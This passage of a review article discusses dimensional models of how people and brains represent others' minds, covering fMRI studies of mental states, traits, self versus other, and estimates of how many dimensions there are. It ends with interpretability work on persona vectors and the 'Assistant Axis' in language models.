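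Unlike the 3d Mind Model, the Mind-space proposal places minds, but not mental states, on dimensions. Conway and colleagues exclude states because a state's rationality, social impact and valence leave out what it is about. The two approaches can still be combined. If an observer can estimate how likely Rosa is to be angry in each kind of situation, averaging over the situations she usually encounters gives her overall weight for anger. The average leaves out when she gets angry, though. Someone angry only at work and someone angry only at home could have the same summed-state pattern, but an observer would need to tell them apart to predict how either will behave at dinner.

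Much of the evidence that Conway and colleagues cite is indirect. For example, people speak more slowly and in shorter sentences to older adults, which suggests that they take account of other people's memory and processing speed as well as their beliefs. But the proposal makes a more distinctive prediction, based on face recognition research. Practice at telling apart faces from another ethnic group slightly reduces people's ability to recognise faces from their own. If Mind-space works the same way, getting to know an unfamiliar group should make people better at inferring its members' thoughts and slightly worse at inferring those of their own group.

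## Whether the self lies in the same space as other people

The experiments on celebrities and mental states asked volunteers about other people. People feel their own tiredness and can observe themselves whenever they are awake, which they can't do with anyone else. The brain might therefore use separate dimensions for one's own traits and states, although it might also use the same ones it uses for other people.

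### The same states in oneself, a friend and a stranger

*The representational structure of mental states generalizes across target people* (Weaverdyck, Thornton and Tamir, 2021) combined three fMRI datasets from 85 volunteers. One came from the 60-state experiment by Tamir and colleagues, which did not specify whose states volunteers were judging. In the other two experiments, volunteers made the same kind of choice between scenarios, but for specific people. In one, 35 volunteers read the scenarios and judged 25 states for themselves, a friend or relative, and a stranger. In the other, 30 volunteers saw pictures, such as whales or an aurora for awe, and judged 30 states for themselves and a stranger. The researchers invented each stranger to differ from the volunteer in politics, religion, hobbies and college major.

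For each volunteer and each person judged, the researchers used RSA to tabulate which states had similar activity patterns in each of 200 brain regions. They then correlated the tables, for example a volunteer's table for their own states with their table for the stranger's states. A correlation above zero means that the states are arranged partly the same way whoever has them.

The tables for different people correlated in most of the mentalizing network: the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus, both temporoparietal junctions and the anterior temporal lobe. Within a single experiment, though, volunteers judged themselves and the stranger using scenarios from the same set, so the scenarios alone could have produced some of the correlation. The strictest test changed both the person and the format, for example by comparing one's own states judged from text with a stranger's states judged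 from pictures. The tables still correlated in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and temporoparietal junction.

Two regions gave mixed results. The precuneus kept the arrangement across people but not between words and pictures. Part of the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex did the reverse, and Weaverdyck and colleagues suggest that this region helps distinguish one person from another.

The analysis did not test rationality, social impact and valence separately. These dimensions probably apply to one's own states too, since they predict how states are arranged for an unspecified person, and the arrangement for the self is similar. The results changed little when the 60-state data, which had supplied the first neural evidence for the 3d Mind Model, were left out. But a correlation above zero does not rule out differences between the self and others.

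### A wider space with much the same arrangement

Two years earlier, Thornton, Weaverdyck and colleagues (2019), in *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others*, had looked for such a difference in the two experiments with specific people. They expected people to distinguish more finely between their own states, such as melancholy, despair and ennui, than between the same states in others. They tested this by averaging, for each person judged, the correlations between all of that person's states.

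In the picture experiment, patterns for the stranger's states correlated more highly with one another than patterns for the volunteer's own states did, but the average difference was only 0.016 (d = 0.46). In the text experiment, volunteers' own states were more distinct from one another than the friend's (d = 0.64) or the stranger's (d = 0.82), while the friend and the stranger did not differ significantly (d = 0.10). The raw differences published for the text experiment are inconsistent, because the self-friend difference (0.004) and the friend-stranger difference (0.006) should sum to the self-stranger difference, which is given as 0.05. At least one is probably a misprint, so the standardized effect sizes are a better guide.

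A wider space can still have the same dimensions. Suppose a friend's joy, anger and sleepiness have the coordinates (2, 1), (−2, 2) and (0, −2) on valence and social impact. The table gives the distances between them and shows two ways another person's states could differ.

| Pair of states | Friend | Self, all coordinates × 1.5 | Stranger, social impact halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and anger | 4.12 | 6.18 | 4.03 |
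| Joy and sleepiness | 3.61 | 5.41 | 2.50 |
| Anger and sleepiness | 4.47 | 6.71 | 2.83 |

The self's distances are 50% larger than the friend's, but the two columns correlate perfectly. Both findings can hold for the same scans because Weaverdyck and colleagues' correlations don't depend on the overall size of a space, and the averages that Thornton and colleagues compared don't reflect its arrangement.

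The stranger's space in the table has the same two axes as the friend's, but social impact has less weight. The arrangement changes too, because anger and sleepiness are no longer the most distant pair. Something similar may happen in the brain. Peacefulness, relaxation, weariness and sleepiness, all low in social impact, lost the most distinctness when people thought about someone else rather than themselves. Thornton and colleagues suggest that the brain may not represent these states finely in other people because they matter little in social interactions.

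*Through the Self, Clearly* illustrates the difference in width with maps of the states in the text experiment, one each for the self, the friend and the stranger. Each map has a circle whose radius is the average distance between states, and the circle for the self is the largest. The researchers computed the maps separately and then rotated them to similar orientations, so their alignment is not further evidence that the axes are the same.

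Overall activity is unlikely to explain why one's own states were more distinct than other people's. Thinking about oneself produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and less in the medial parietal cortex, but one's own states were more distinct in both. Noise is harder to rule out because it lowers the correlation between any two patterns. If volunteers' thoughts about themselves varied more from trial to trial than their thoughts about others, that alone would make their own states look more distinct. Checking how well each state's pattern repeats across scanning runs would show whether this happened.

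There is weak behavioural evidence for the same conclusion. In an online study, 46 participants rated how similar pairs of mental states were for themselves, someone close and a stranger, on a six-point scale. On average, they rated other people's states as 0.15 points more similar to one another than their own (p = 0.033). Whether the states were one's own explained 0.2% of the variation in ratings (marginal R² = 0.002). Adding differences between raters and between pairs of states raised this to 40%. The difference between the self and the close person alone was not significant.

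The researchers also chose the 15 states that lost the most distinctness in the text experiment, so the average effect across all states is probably even smaller. A follow-up with 346 participants used ten states, again chosen to favour a difference. Participants rated the stranger's states 0.23 points more similar to one another than the close person's, a difference that explained 0.5% of the variation. These judgements therefore seem to depend far less on whose states are being rated than on which states they are.

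### Other people's preferences measured from one's own

If the brain represents the self as a point in the same space as other people, it could use that point as a reference for locating them. Psychologists have found that people often judge someone else's preferences by starting from their own and adjusting, usually by too little, a process called egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment.

Rodríguez Aramendía, Esposito and Kaplan (2025), in *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, tested whether the brain does this even when a task doesn't require it. Volunteers rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to do everyday things, such as eat spicy food or cycle to work. They rated two fictional individuals and two groups, city dwellers and village dwellers, in the same way. In the scanner, they learned how a stranger's preference compared with one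 of the individuals', then decided whether the stranger was closer to one of the groups or to a "normal" group whose rating was always 5.

For example, if a volunteer had given the individual a 3 for cycling to work and the stranger was 4 points higher, the stranger would be at 7, closer to village dwellers at 8 than to the normal group at 5. This calculation doesn't use the volunteer's own rating.

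Activity patterns nevertheless reflected how far the group's rating was from the volunteer's own. Trials with similar distances evoked similar patterns in the left hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, both best known for memory and navigation, and in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex. Before the scan, volunteers had also taken longer to give group ratings that were further from their own, as they would if they started from their own rating and adjusted it step by step.

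The evidence is preliminary. The researchers recruited 30 volunteers but could analyse data from only 20, and the hippocampal result only just reached significance (p = 0.046) after correction for the number of voxels in the hippocampus alone. They found the effect for groups but not for individuals, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment can't show that anchoring is specific to groups.

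Measuring other people relative to oneself doesn't require a separate space. If a volunteer's own rating is 6, groups rated 8 and 3 become +2 and −3, which are still 5 points apart. The different brain regions that Chavez, Guthrie and Kapustka found in their groups of acquaintances suggest that the brain may keep both the original and the self-relative measurements.

### Valence and the person concerned

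Researchers can also look for the self as a dimension. In *Optimistic people are all alike*, Yanagisawa, Nakai and colleagues (2025) scanned 37 married people in one experiment and 50 in another. Participants spent ten seconds imagining each event happening to themselves or to their partner. The events were positive (such as taking an epic trip around the world), neutral or negative (such as being fired), and the 37-person experiment also included events related to death.

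The researchers analysed patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex with INDSCAL, a form of multidimensional scaling that finds axes common to all participants but lets each participant weight them differently. In both experiments, one axis separated positive from negative events and another separated the self from the partner. A good event therefore lay towards the same end of the valence axis whether it happened to the participant or to the partner.

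The design made these axes likely because the conditions differed only in the kind of event and the person concerned, so a rationality axis, for example, could not have emerged. The two experiments also had only eight and six conditions, and in the one with six, the correlation between the valence axis and independent ratings of the events narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The results still suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex can represent how good an event is separately from whom it affects.

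Participants who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire gave more weight to the valence axis, so their patterns for good and bad events were further apart. The correlation was 0.69 in the smaller experiment and 0.30 in the larger one. In the smaller experiment, more optimistic participants also gave less weight to the difference between themselves and their partner, but this correlation was not significant in the larger one.

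### Having a trait and representing one

In this experiment, optimism was a trait of the participants, and nobody asked them to think about an optimistic person. In Thornton and Mitchell's celebrity experiment, the traits belonged to the people volunteers thought about, such as Bill Nye. Researchers compare different participants' brains to study the traits people have, and compare one participant's neural patterns for different people to study how people represent traits.

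When people judge themselves, it is easy to confuse having a trait with representing it. Someone who decides that she is shy is representing shyness and is probably shy, but she could be wrong. Mental states raise the same problem. Weaverdyck and colleagues caution that their results concern concepts of states, not first-hand experience. For example, a volunteer can be wide awake while choosing the scenario that would make him sleepiest.

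The same dimensions can serve for oneself and for others, so a pattern's position along a dimension is not enough to identify whose trait or state it represents. Suppose an encoding model fitted to celebrities gives a strongly negative estimate of valence from a new volunteer's medial prefrontal cortex. She could be thinking about a cruel politician or remembering her own misery, or she could be in a bad mood. The estimate could even have the opposite sign from the other person's state, since an enemy's joy can be unpleasant to think about. Freeman and Stolier's doubt about the invented characters is an example of this problem. A similar question arises for language models, because a direction for a trait might be active when a model is only describing someone who has it.

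Other information in the same scan can help identify the person being judged. Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*, trained classifiers on brain scans of 21 adults who judged how well trait words described themselves or another person, or counted the words' syllables. They then tested the classifiers on 211 people from other laboratories. Given one image of each kind from the same person, a classifier distinguished judgements about the self from judgements about someone else 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another classifier, trained to separate both kinds of judgement from counting syllables, was right 98% of the time.

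Judging oneself and judging someone else therefore share much of their brain activity, but also differ in ways that recur in new people. The difference was smaller in people with schizophrenia than in healthy adults, and larger in older adolescents than in younger ones. Each image combined judgements about many traits, so these classifiers can indicate whom someone is judging, but not which trait they are considering or whether they have it themselves.

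Information about the person may not be fully separate from valence. Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues describe earlier work in which thinking about oneself evoked patterns in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex similar to those for positive feelings. A classifier trained to detect the self could therefore partly be detecting that people think well of themselves. According to Thornton, the invented stranger in the experiments on distinctness was meant to be unlikeable as well as unfamiliar, so comparisons with the stranger mix liking with the difference between self and other.

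To separate having a trait from representing it, researchers could scan shy and outgoing volunteers while each judges both shy and outgoing people. Patterns that represent shyness should depend on the person judged, regardless of who is judging. Patterns that reflect a volunteer's own shyness should differ between shy and outgoing volunteers even when they judge the same person. Volunteers would also need to judge themselves, to show whether the dimension that separates shy from outgoing people also predicts where they place themselves.

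## How many dimensions the brain uses

Weaverdyck and colleagues found that the brain arranges mental states in partly the same way regardless of who has them, but they did not count the dimensions of that arrangement. Other researchers' estimates range from two to several dozen, and much of the disagreement arises because they were counting different things.

### Three things to count

| What researchers count | Usual method | What limits the count |
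|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that summarise people's ratings | PCA or factor analysis | The scales and items in the questionnaire |
| Dimensions that predict which items evoke similar activity patterns | RSA with a list of candidates | The list, and noise in the scans |
| Dimensions along which the activity patterns reliably differ | Comparison of repeated measurements | The number of items, the amount of data and the resolution of fMRI |

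PCA alone cannot show how many dimensions of brain activity are reliable, because it also finds directions that contain only noise. To identify the reliable ones, researchers can find directions in one part of the data and check whether items keep their positions along them in another part. Along a noise direction, the two sets of positions should be unrelated.

The three counts can differ widely for the same brain region. Suppose a region's patterns have 100 units of reliable variance, with 40 along one direction, 20 along each of two others, and 1 along each of 20 more. The first three directions account for 80% of this variance, about the share that Thornton and Tamir reported for the 3d Mind Model, but the region has 23 reliable dimensions. The participation ratio is 100² / (40² + 2 × 20² + 20 × 1²), or about 4.1. If raters had scored the items on only two scales, PCA on the ratings would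 find at most two dimensions.

The 20 weak directions could still matter, for example if people need them to tell disappointment from annoyance. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that a few trait dimensions may explain most of the variance in ratings while many more are reliable and necessary for social judgements. Conversely, Connor et al. found 13 interpretable factors in descriptions of profile pictures, including stylishness, but the mentalizing network may not respond to how stylish someone is.

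### Features of emotional events

The main evidence for a larger space comes from Skerry and Saxe, who wrote 200 stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear and refuses to compensate her. In another, Dana finds her parents holding the puppy she has always wanted. Online readers chose the intended emotion from the 20 labels 65% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

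Skerry and Saxe tested three accounts of how people infer others' emotions. The first, Russell's circumplex, describes emotions by their valence and arousal. The second treats every emotion as a mixture of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The third, drawn from appraisal theory, holds that emotions depend on how people interpret events. They represented it with 38 questions about each story, such as whether someone caused the situation on purpose or by accident. A classifier using only the ratings on these questions identified the emotion in new stories 57% of the time, better than classifiers based on either of the other accounts.

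In the scanner, 22 volunteers read each story for 13 seconds and rated the intensity of the character's experience. Classifiers identified the emotion from activity patterns more often than chance in every mentalizing region. This alone does not show that the regions represent many dimensions. Classifiers could beat chance even if a region represented only valence, since knowing that a story is unpleasant rules out joy and pride.

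RSA gave a more specific result. The table shows the average correlation (Kendall's tau) between the dissimilarities each model predicts and those measured in the dorsal (upper) and middle parts of individual volunteers' medial prefrontal cortex.

| Model | Dorsal | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| 38 event features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ten of the event features | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
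| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Word frequencies | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All 20 emotions equally different | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The 38 features significantly outperformed every rival model in these two regions. In the other mentalizing regions, they did not significantly outperform every rival, though they scored highest in all but the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, where word frequencies did best.

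Valence and arousal did fairly well, and several event features, such as pleasantness, are close to valence. Skerry and Saxe accept that valence helps organise what people know about emotions, but argue that it is not enough. Their results also don't support 38 as the number of dimensions. The ten features that captured the most unique variation in the ratings matched the brain data almost as well as all 38. The RSA compared average patterns for 20 emotions, and 20 points can differ along at most 19 directions, however many features describe them.

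Some of what people use to infer others' feelings may not fit any list of features. Skerry and Saxe compare someone who eats a whole cake and then vows to diet with someone who vows to diet and then eats a whole cake. The events are the same, but their order changes what the person probably feels.

### Why a longer list does not automatically win

In an ordinary regression, adding a predictor cannot worsen the fit to the data used for fitting, because a useless predictor can get a weight of zero. Standard RSA has no weights to adjust, so irrelevant features can make the fit worse.

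In the earlier example with four people, distances on warmth and competence correlated with the invented neural dissimilarities at 0.88. Suppose the theory also includes a third score, on which B and C get 6 and A and D get 2. Every pair is now 5.66 apart. The theory then predicts that all pairs will evoke equally similar patterns, so it can't explain why some pairs have larger neural dissimilarities than others.

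A longer list can still help indirectly. Several overlapping questions about pleasantness average out raters' errors and give pleasantness more weight in the distances. If the brain gives more weight to valence than to arousal, such a list could match it better than a model that weights the two equally. Some of the event features' advantage could therefore come from better weights or more reliable ratings rather than from extra dimensions. Fitting weights for valence and arousal on some volunteers and testing them on others would show how much comes from the weights.

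### Whether the 58-dimension comparison answers the challenge

Tamir and colleagues published their three dimensions of mental states four months after Skerry and Saxe's study, which had tested valence and arousal but not rationality or social impact. When Thornton and Tamir later compared 58 candidate dimensions, three still gave the best account of the neural similarities. This result may not answer the argument for many dimensions, because the studies differed in their candidate dimensions, their stimuli and how they treated brain regions.

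Even if some of the 42 candidates added to the original scales resembled the event features, raters would have had to apply them to a state in general. People can say whether an airline lost Caitlin's bags on purpose, but whether someone causes embarrassment on purpose depends on the occasion.

The stimuli probably matter more. The 60 mental states included planning and exhaustion as well as emotions, so they varied widely in rationality. The 20 conditions in the story experiment were all emotions, which would sit close together near the emotional end of that dimension. Rationality would therefore do little to separate anger from disappointment, and telling them apart would require finer distinctions. The stories also gave volunteers much more detail about what had happened than the short scenarios did.

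Tamir and colleagues tested their dimensions across the whole mentalizing network, whereas Skerry and Saxe tested each region separately. In Skerry and Saxe's analysis, the event features clearly outperformed all the alternatives only in the two medial prefrontal regions. An advantage limited to part of the network could disappear in an analysis of the whole network.

Both sets of results could therefore be right. A few broad dimensions may explain most of the differences between states as varied as planning and fury, while the brain also registers finer differences among emotions. To test this directly, researchers could have raters score the 200 stories on rationality, social impact and valence, then check whether these three dimensions explain the same neural data as well as the ten event features do. If they did, the case for a larger space would be much weaker.

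### Different dimensions in different regions

*Mentalizing regions represent distributed, continuous, and abstract dimensions of others' beliefs* (Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence that the regions of the mentalizing network do not share one space, in which case a single count of dimensions for the whole network makes less sense. Seventeen volunteers listened to 40 stories in which a character came to believe something, for example that a wolf was outside. In one version she saw large, fresh paw prints in good light, in another she saw old markings in dim light, and in others she heard a growl or a friend told her about the prints. Half the stories ended happily and half sadly. Volunteers only had to say whether the character felt happy or sad, so they did not need to assess the evidence.

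Activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction distinguished strong from weak evidence 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Patterns in the left temporoparietal junction distinguished seeing from hearing 59% of the time, and patterns in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex distinguished happy from sad endings 57% of the time. None of these distinctions could be decoded from activity in 14 regions involved in language.

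These accuracies are low. The result for happy and sad endings came from only 13 volunteers and was not significant after correction for testing three regions (p = 0.038 against a threshold of 0.017). Failing to detect a quality in a region is also weak evidence that the region does not represent it. Koster-Hale and colleagues therefore compared the regions directly. Online ratings of how happy each character felt predicted the classifier's decisions better in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex than in the right temporoparietal junction, and the reverse was true for ratings of how good the evidence was.

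They then reanalysed an experiment on moral judgement with different volunteers. In one of its stories, Grace thinks a white powder is sugar, and its container is either labelled "sugar" or unlabelled. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction again distinguished good evidence for a belief from poor evidence, but only 54% of the time. Activity in the right superior temporal sulcus, a nearby region, had distinguished them in the first experiment but did not in the second.

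The 3d Mind Model has no dimension for the quality of someone's evidence. Its rationality dimension depends on the kind of mental state, and believing that there is a wolf outside is the same kind of state whether the paw prints are fresh or old. A count of dimensions based on kinds of state will therefore miss what a brain region represents about why someone holds a belief.

The story experiment gives more mixed evidence on how much the regions differ. Combining all the mentalizing regions improved the classification of the 20 emotions over the best single region, so different regions may carry different details. Combining them did not help with valence, for which the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex alone reached 61% and the combination 58%. The emotions were arranged in much the same way in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction. When Skerry and Saxe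 split the data in half, the two halves correlated at 0.178 within a region and 0.164 between the two regions. The regions probably share much of their structure but differ in emphasis.

Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues summarise the earlier study as showing that pleasantness for the character best explains medial prefrontal patterns. The earlier paper concluded that valence alone does not account for those patterns. Both can be true if pleasantness is the best single feature but a larger set of features explains the patterns better.

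### Emotions that people feel themselves

Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) give one of the highest estimates of the number of dimensions in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*. They analysed fMRI responses to 2,185 videos. Earlier viewers had reported that the videos evoked at least 27 distinct emotions. Activity patterns in many brain regions predicted dozens of emotions, and the combination of regions differed between emotions. Emotion categories predicted brain responses better than broad dimensions such as valence did.

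This experiment concerned emotions that the videos evoked in the viewers themselves. Feeling disgusted by a video may involve bodily reactions that are absent when judging what would disgust a stranger. Videos that evoke the same emotion probably also have similar content, which could help to predict brain responses in visual regions. The result makes a space of only two or three dimensions less plausible for felt emotion, but is only indirect evidence about how people represent the emotions of others. Its most useful lesson for research on other minds may be that thousands of items can reveal distinctions that 20 or 60 are too few to show.

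### Ratings depend on the comparison

Studies that use only ratings also find different numbers of dimensions with different procedures. Gray, Gray and Wegner had each participant compare pairs of characters, such as a robot and an infant, on a single capacity, such as joy, and found two dimensions, agency and experience. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) had each participant judge one or two characters, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Across four studies with more than 1,400 participants, factor analysis gave three factors, which they named body, heart and mind.

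These factors split both agency and experience. Among the forms of experience, hunger belonged to the body and pride to the heart. Among the forms of agency, remembering things belonged to the mind and telling right from wrong to the heart. Weisman and colleagues found agency and experience again when they used their own 40 capacities with the original procedure, so the choice of capacities does not explain the change.

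Asking people to compare a robot with an infant shows how they think beings differ, while asking them to judge many capacities of one robot shows which capacities they think go together. The results of brain experiments may also depend on the task, since comparing people could favour different dimensions from comparing mental states.

Two studies can also agree on the number of dimensions and disagree about what they are. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* reports four studies that used a larger pool of capacities and varied questions. They also found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. The heart dimension is not the same as affect, because it includes telling right from wrong, which sounds more like moral regulation. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, American adults judging infants and children separated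 social connection, such as love and humour, from negative affect, such as distress and frustration. Earlier studies of how people attribute minds had no obvious equivalent of these two factors.

### Famous people and strangers

Kim and colleagues found that the number of dimensions also depends on whom raters are judging. In ratings on 13 traits, one principal component explained 60.3% of the variance for famous people and 83.5% for strangers known only by a single act. For strangers, this component was mostly valence. After the researchers removed it, the relationships between traits still repeated across random halves of the strangers (tau = 0.24), though less reliably than for famous people (tau = 0.63).

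Agreeableness and conscientiousness were the best single predictors of how similar people judged two strangers to be, while dominance and intelligence were the best for famous people. All 13 traits together explained 80% of the variance in similarity judgements for strangers but only 39% for famous people. Noise in the judgements may account for some of the unexplained variance, but people probably also compare celebrities on qualities that the 13 traits leave out.

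Models trained on famous people could predict similarity between strangers, but most models trained on strangers predicted similarity between famous people no better than guessing the average. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the space for famous people contains the dimensions used for strangers, plus additional ones.

This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems, because it appears whenever a trait predicts similarity more closely in one group than in the other, whatever the reason. When the variables are standardised, a one-trait model has a single slope, b, equal to the correlation between trait differences and similarity judgements in the training group. If that correlation is r in the other group, the model explains 2br − b² of the variance there. For agreeableness, the correlation was 0.88 among strangers and 0.205 among famous people. Training on strangers and testing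 on famous people therefore gives 2 × 0.88 × 0.205 − 0.88², or −0.41, while the reverse gives 2 × 0.205 × 0.88 − 0.205², or 0.32. Both values match the published results.

One such reason would be that the brain uses fewer dimensions for strangers. Another is that 240 of the 300 acts were either clearly moral, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen, or clearly immoral. Whether two acts had the same valence explained 72% of the variance in how similar the strangers seemed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that strongly good and bad acts should have made other dimensions harder to find. The structure that remained after they removed the main component is therefore better evidence for extra dimensions than the asymmetry between the groups.

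### What scanners, averages and short lists hide

An fMRI experiment can miss dimensions that neurons represent. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond more when a character has strong evidence, and the other half respond more when the evidence is weak. The voxel's total response would be the same in both cases, so the scan would not show the difference. fMRI therefore detects dimensions more easily when they vary over larger patches of tissue. In the story experiment, classifiers that used neural patterns were far less accurate than readers, who were 65% accurate. Skerry and Saxe point out that the regions may lack some of the information readers use, or that the scans may blur it.

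Averaging across people hides dimensions that only some of them use. Even a shared dimension can fade if it appears in slightly different places in each brain. Researchers can partly correct for this by rotating one person's response patterns to match another's on one set of items, then using new items to test which dimensions the two people share.

The choice of items affects which dimensions researchers find as well as how many. Thornton and Mitchell chose celebrities who were as different as possible, which helps to reveal broad dimensions such as power. A set of 60 physicists would differ less in intelligence, and the brain might distinguish them mainly by personality or by what they discovered.

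Longer lists of people would help, but they would take much more scanning time. Thornton and Mitchell's volunteers needed a little over an hour to judge 60 people. With the same number of judgements per person, 600 people would take each volunteer more than ten hours. Some vision researchers accept such long scanning times and scan only a handful of volunteers, who look at thousands of images. Having so few volunteers would be a bigger limitation in studying impressions of other people, because volunteers can have quite different views of the same person.

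## How persona spaces are found in language models

Researchers can have a language model answer hundreds of thousands of questions in character and record its internal activations, without the limits on scanning time that restrict brain experiments. They can also change those activations and see how the answers change, whereas magnetic pulses can disrupt a brain region but can't set its activity to a chosen pattern.

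### Activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3 8B.

An activation vector plays the same role as an activity pattern, with one number for each internal unit instead of each voxel. The same text produces essentially the same numbers each time, so there is almost no measurement noise. But models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, and researchers still average the activation vectors over many answers.

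Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is much like the correlation between two activity patterns.

### A vector for one trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy. Another language model writes pairs of instructions, one for the trait and one against it. For "impolite", one instruction is to be harsh and the other is to stay respectful. The model being studied then answers the same questions under each instruction.

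Models don't always follow such instructions, so another language model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard the failures. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, keeps a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other answer scores below 50. The researchers average the activation vectors over all the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtract:

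persona vector = average for answers with the trait − average for answers without it

Suppose a model has only three units. Their activations average (5, 1, 4) for impolite answers and (2, 1, 6) for polite ones. Subtracting the polite average from the impolite one gives the persona vector for impoliteness, (3, 0, −2). The middle number is 0 because that unit's average activation is the same for both. To place an answer along this direction, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and add the results. The average impolite answer scores 7 and the average polite answer scores −6. A new answer with activations (4, 1, 5) scores 2, slightly closer to the impolite average.

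The subtraction removes what the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If impolite answers also tend to be shorter, the vector will partly represent length. The negative words in the definitions of undesirable traits caused the same problem in the brain experiment by Alcalá-López and colleagues.

Other researchers have used this method widely. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a vector for empathy in a small Llama model, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits. But the number of vectors doesn't show how many independent directions they span, just as rating celebrities on 13 traits did not mean that people judged them on 13 dimensions.

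### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the main directions in persona space by mapping many characters at once. They studied three models whose internal numbers researchers can examine: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers first train a base model to predict text of all kinds, then train it further to produce a chat model that answers as a helpful assistant. The researchers wanted to know where this default assistant lies among the other characters a model can play.

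The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, to list 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five instructions for each role, such as one telling the model to act as a programmer who loves debugging. Under each instruction, the models answered the same 240 questions, including "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" That gave 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,200 answers from each model without a role, using either no instructions or neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".

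GPT-4.1 mini sorted the answers into three groups. In fully role-played answers, the tested model took on the character and did not mention being an AI. In somewhat role-played answers, it identified itself as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded the rest. For each role, they made a separate vector from each of the two remaining groups that had at least ten answers, so the robot role, for example, could have both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The 275 roles gave 448 vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama.

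Each role vector is the model's average middle-layer activation over the tokens of the role's answers. The researchers subtracted the mean role vector from each one, which removes what the roles have in common, and ran PCA on the results.

Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If Llama's 377 vectors had varied equally in every direction, reaching 70% would have taken more than 260 components. Persona space is therefore low-dimensional in these models, though much less so in Llama than in Gemma.

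In 18,777 ordinary chat answers, where no model was asked to play a character, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Some directions vary a lot in any text, so it would be useful to compare these figures with the share explained by the same number of components computed from the chat answers themselves.

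### What the components distinguish

Different models have different units, so researchers can't directly compare a direction in Gemma with one in Llama. Lu and colleagues instead computed each role's loading, which is how closely its vector lines up with a component, and correlated the loadings across models. Like RSA, this method compares how the items are arranged, so it doesn't require matching individual units.

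| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster ↔ engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer ↔ evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit ↔ interpreter, tutor |
| Second | chef, bartender ↔ synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive ↔ procrastinator, amateur | avatar, egregore ↔ teenager, amateur |
| Third | archaeologist, collector ↔ teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor ↔ hacker, spy | idealist, survivor ↔ robot, mathematician |

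(An egregore is a spirit that arises from the thoughts of a group.)

The first component runs from fantastical or unconventional characters to roles whose work resembles an AI assistant's, and its loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The loadings on the second component correlated at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, and in both models it seems to separate collective beings from individuals. Gemma's second component correlated with theirs at less than 0.61 and looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

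The names of these components are as uncertain as the names of dimensions in brain studies. Lu and colleagues chose them by reading the roles at each end of a component, and they put question marks on their labels for the third. Gemma's labels are especially uncertain because the main text describes its three components with roles that the appendix attributes to the base model, while the appendix lists different roles for the chat model. The researchers may have swapped the two lists.

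To test whether assistant training had created these components, the researchers ran the chat model's answers through Gemma's base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, so the base model already represents nearly the same differences between characters when it processes their answers. This doesn't show that it would play the characters in the same way, because it only processed text the chat model had written.

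### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of all fully role-played role vectors

The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to the model's normal state. In its summary of the study, Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs several of the researchers, calls the first component itself the Assistant Axis. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that relies on the result, does the same. The two directions are similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. At 0.71, the angle between them is about 45 degrees, and only half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component.

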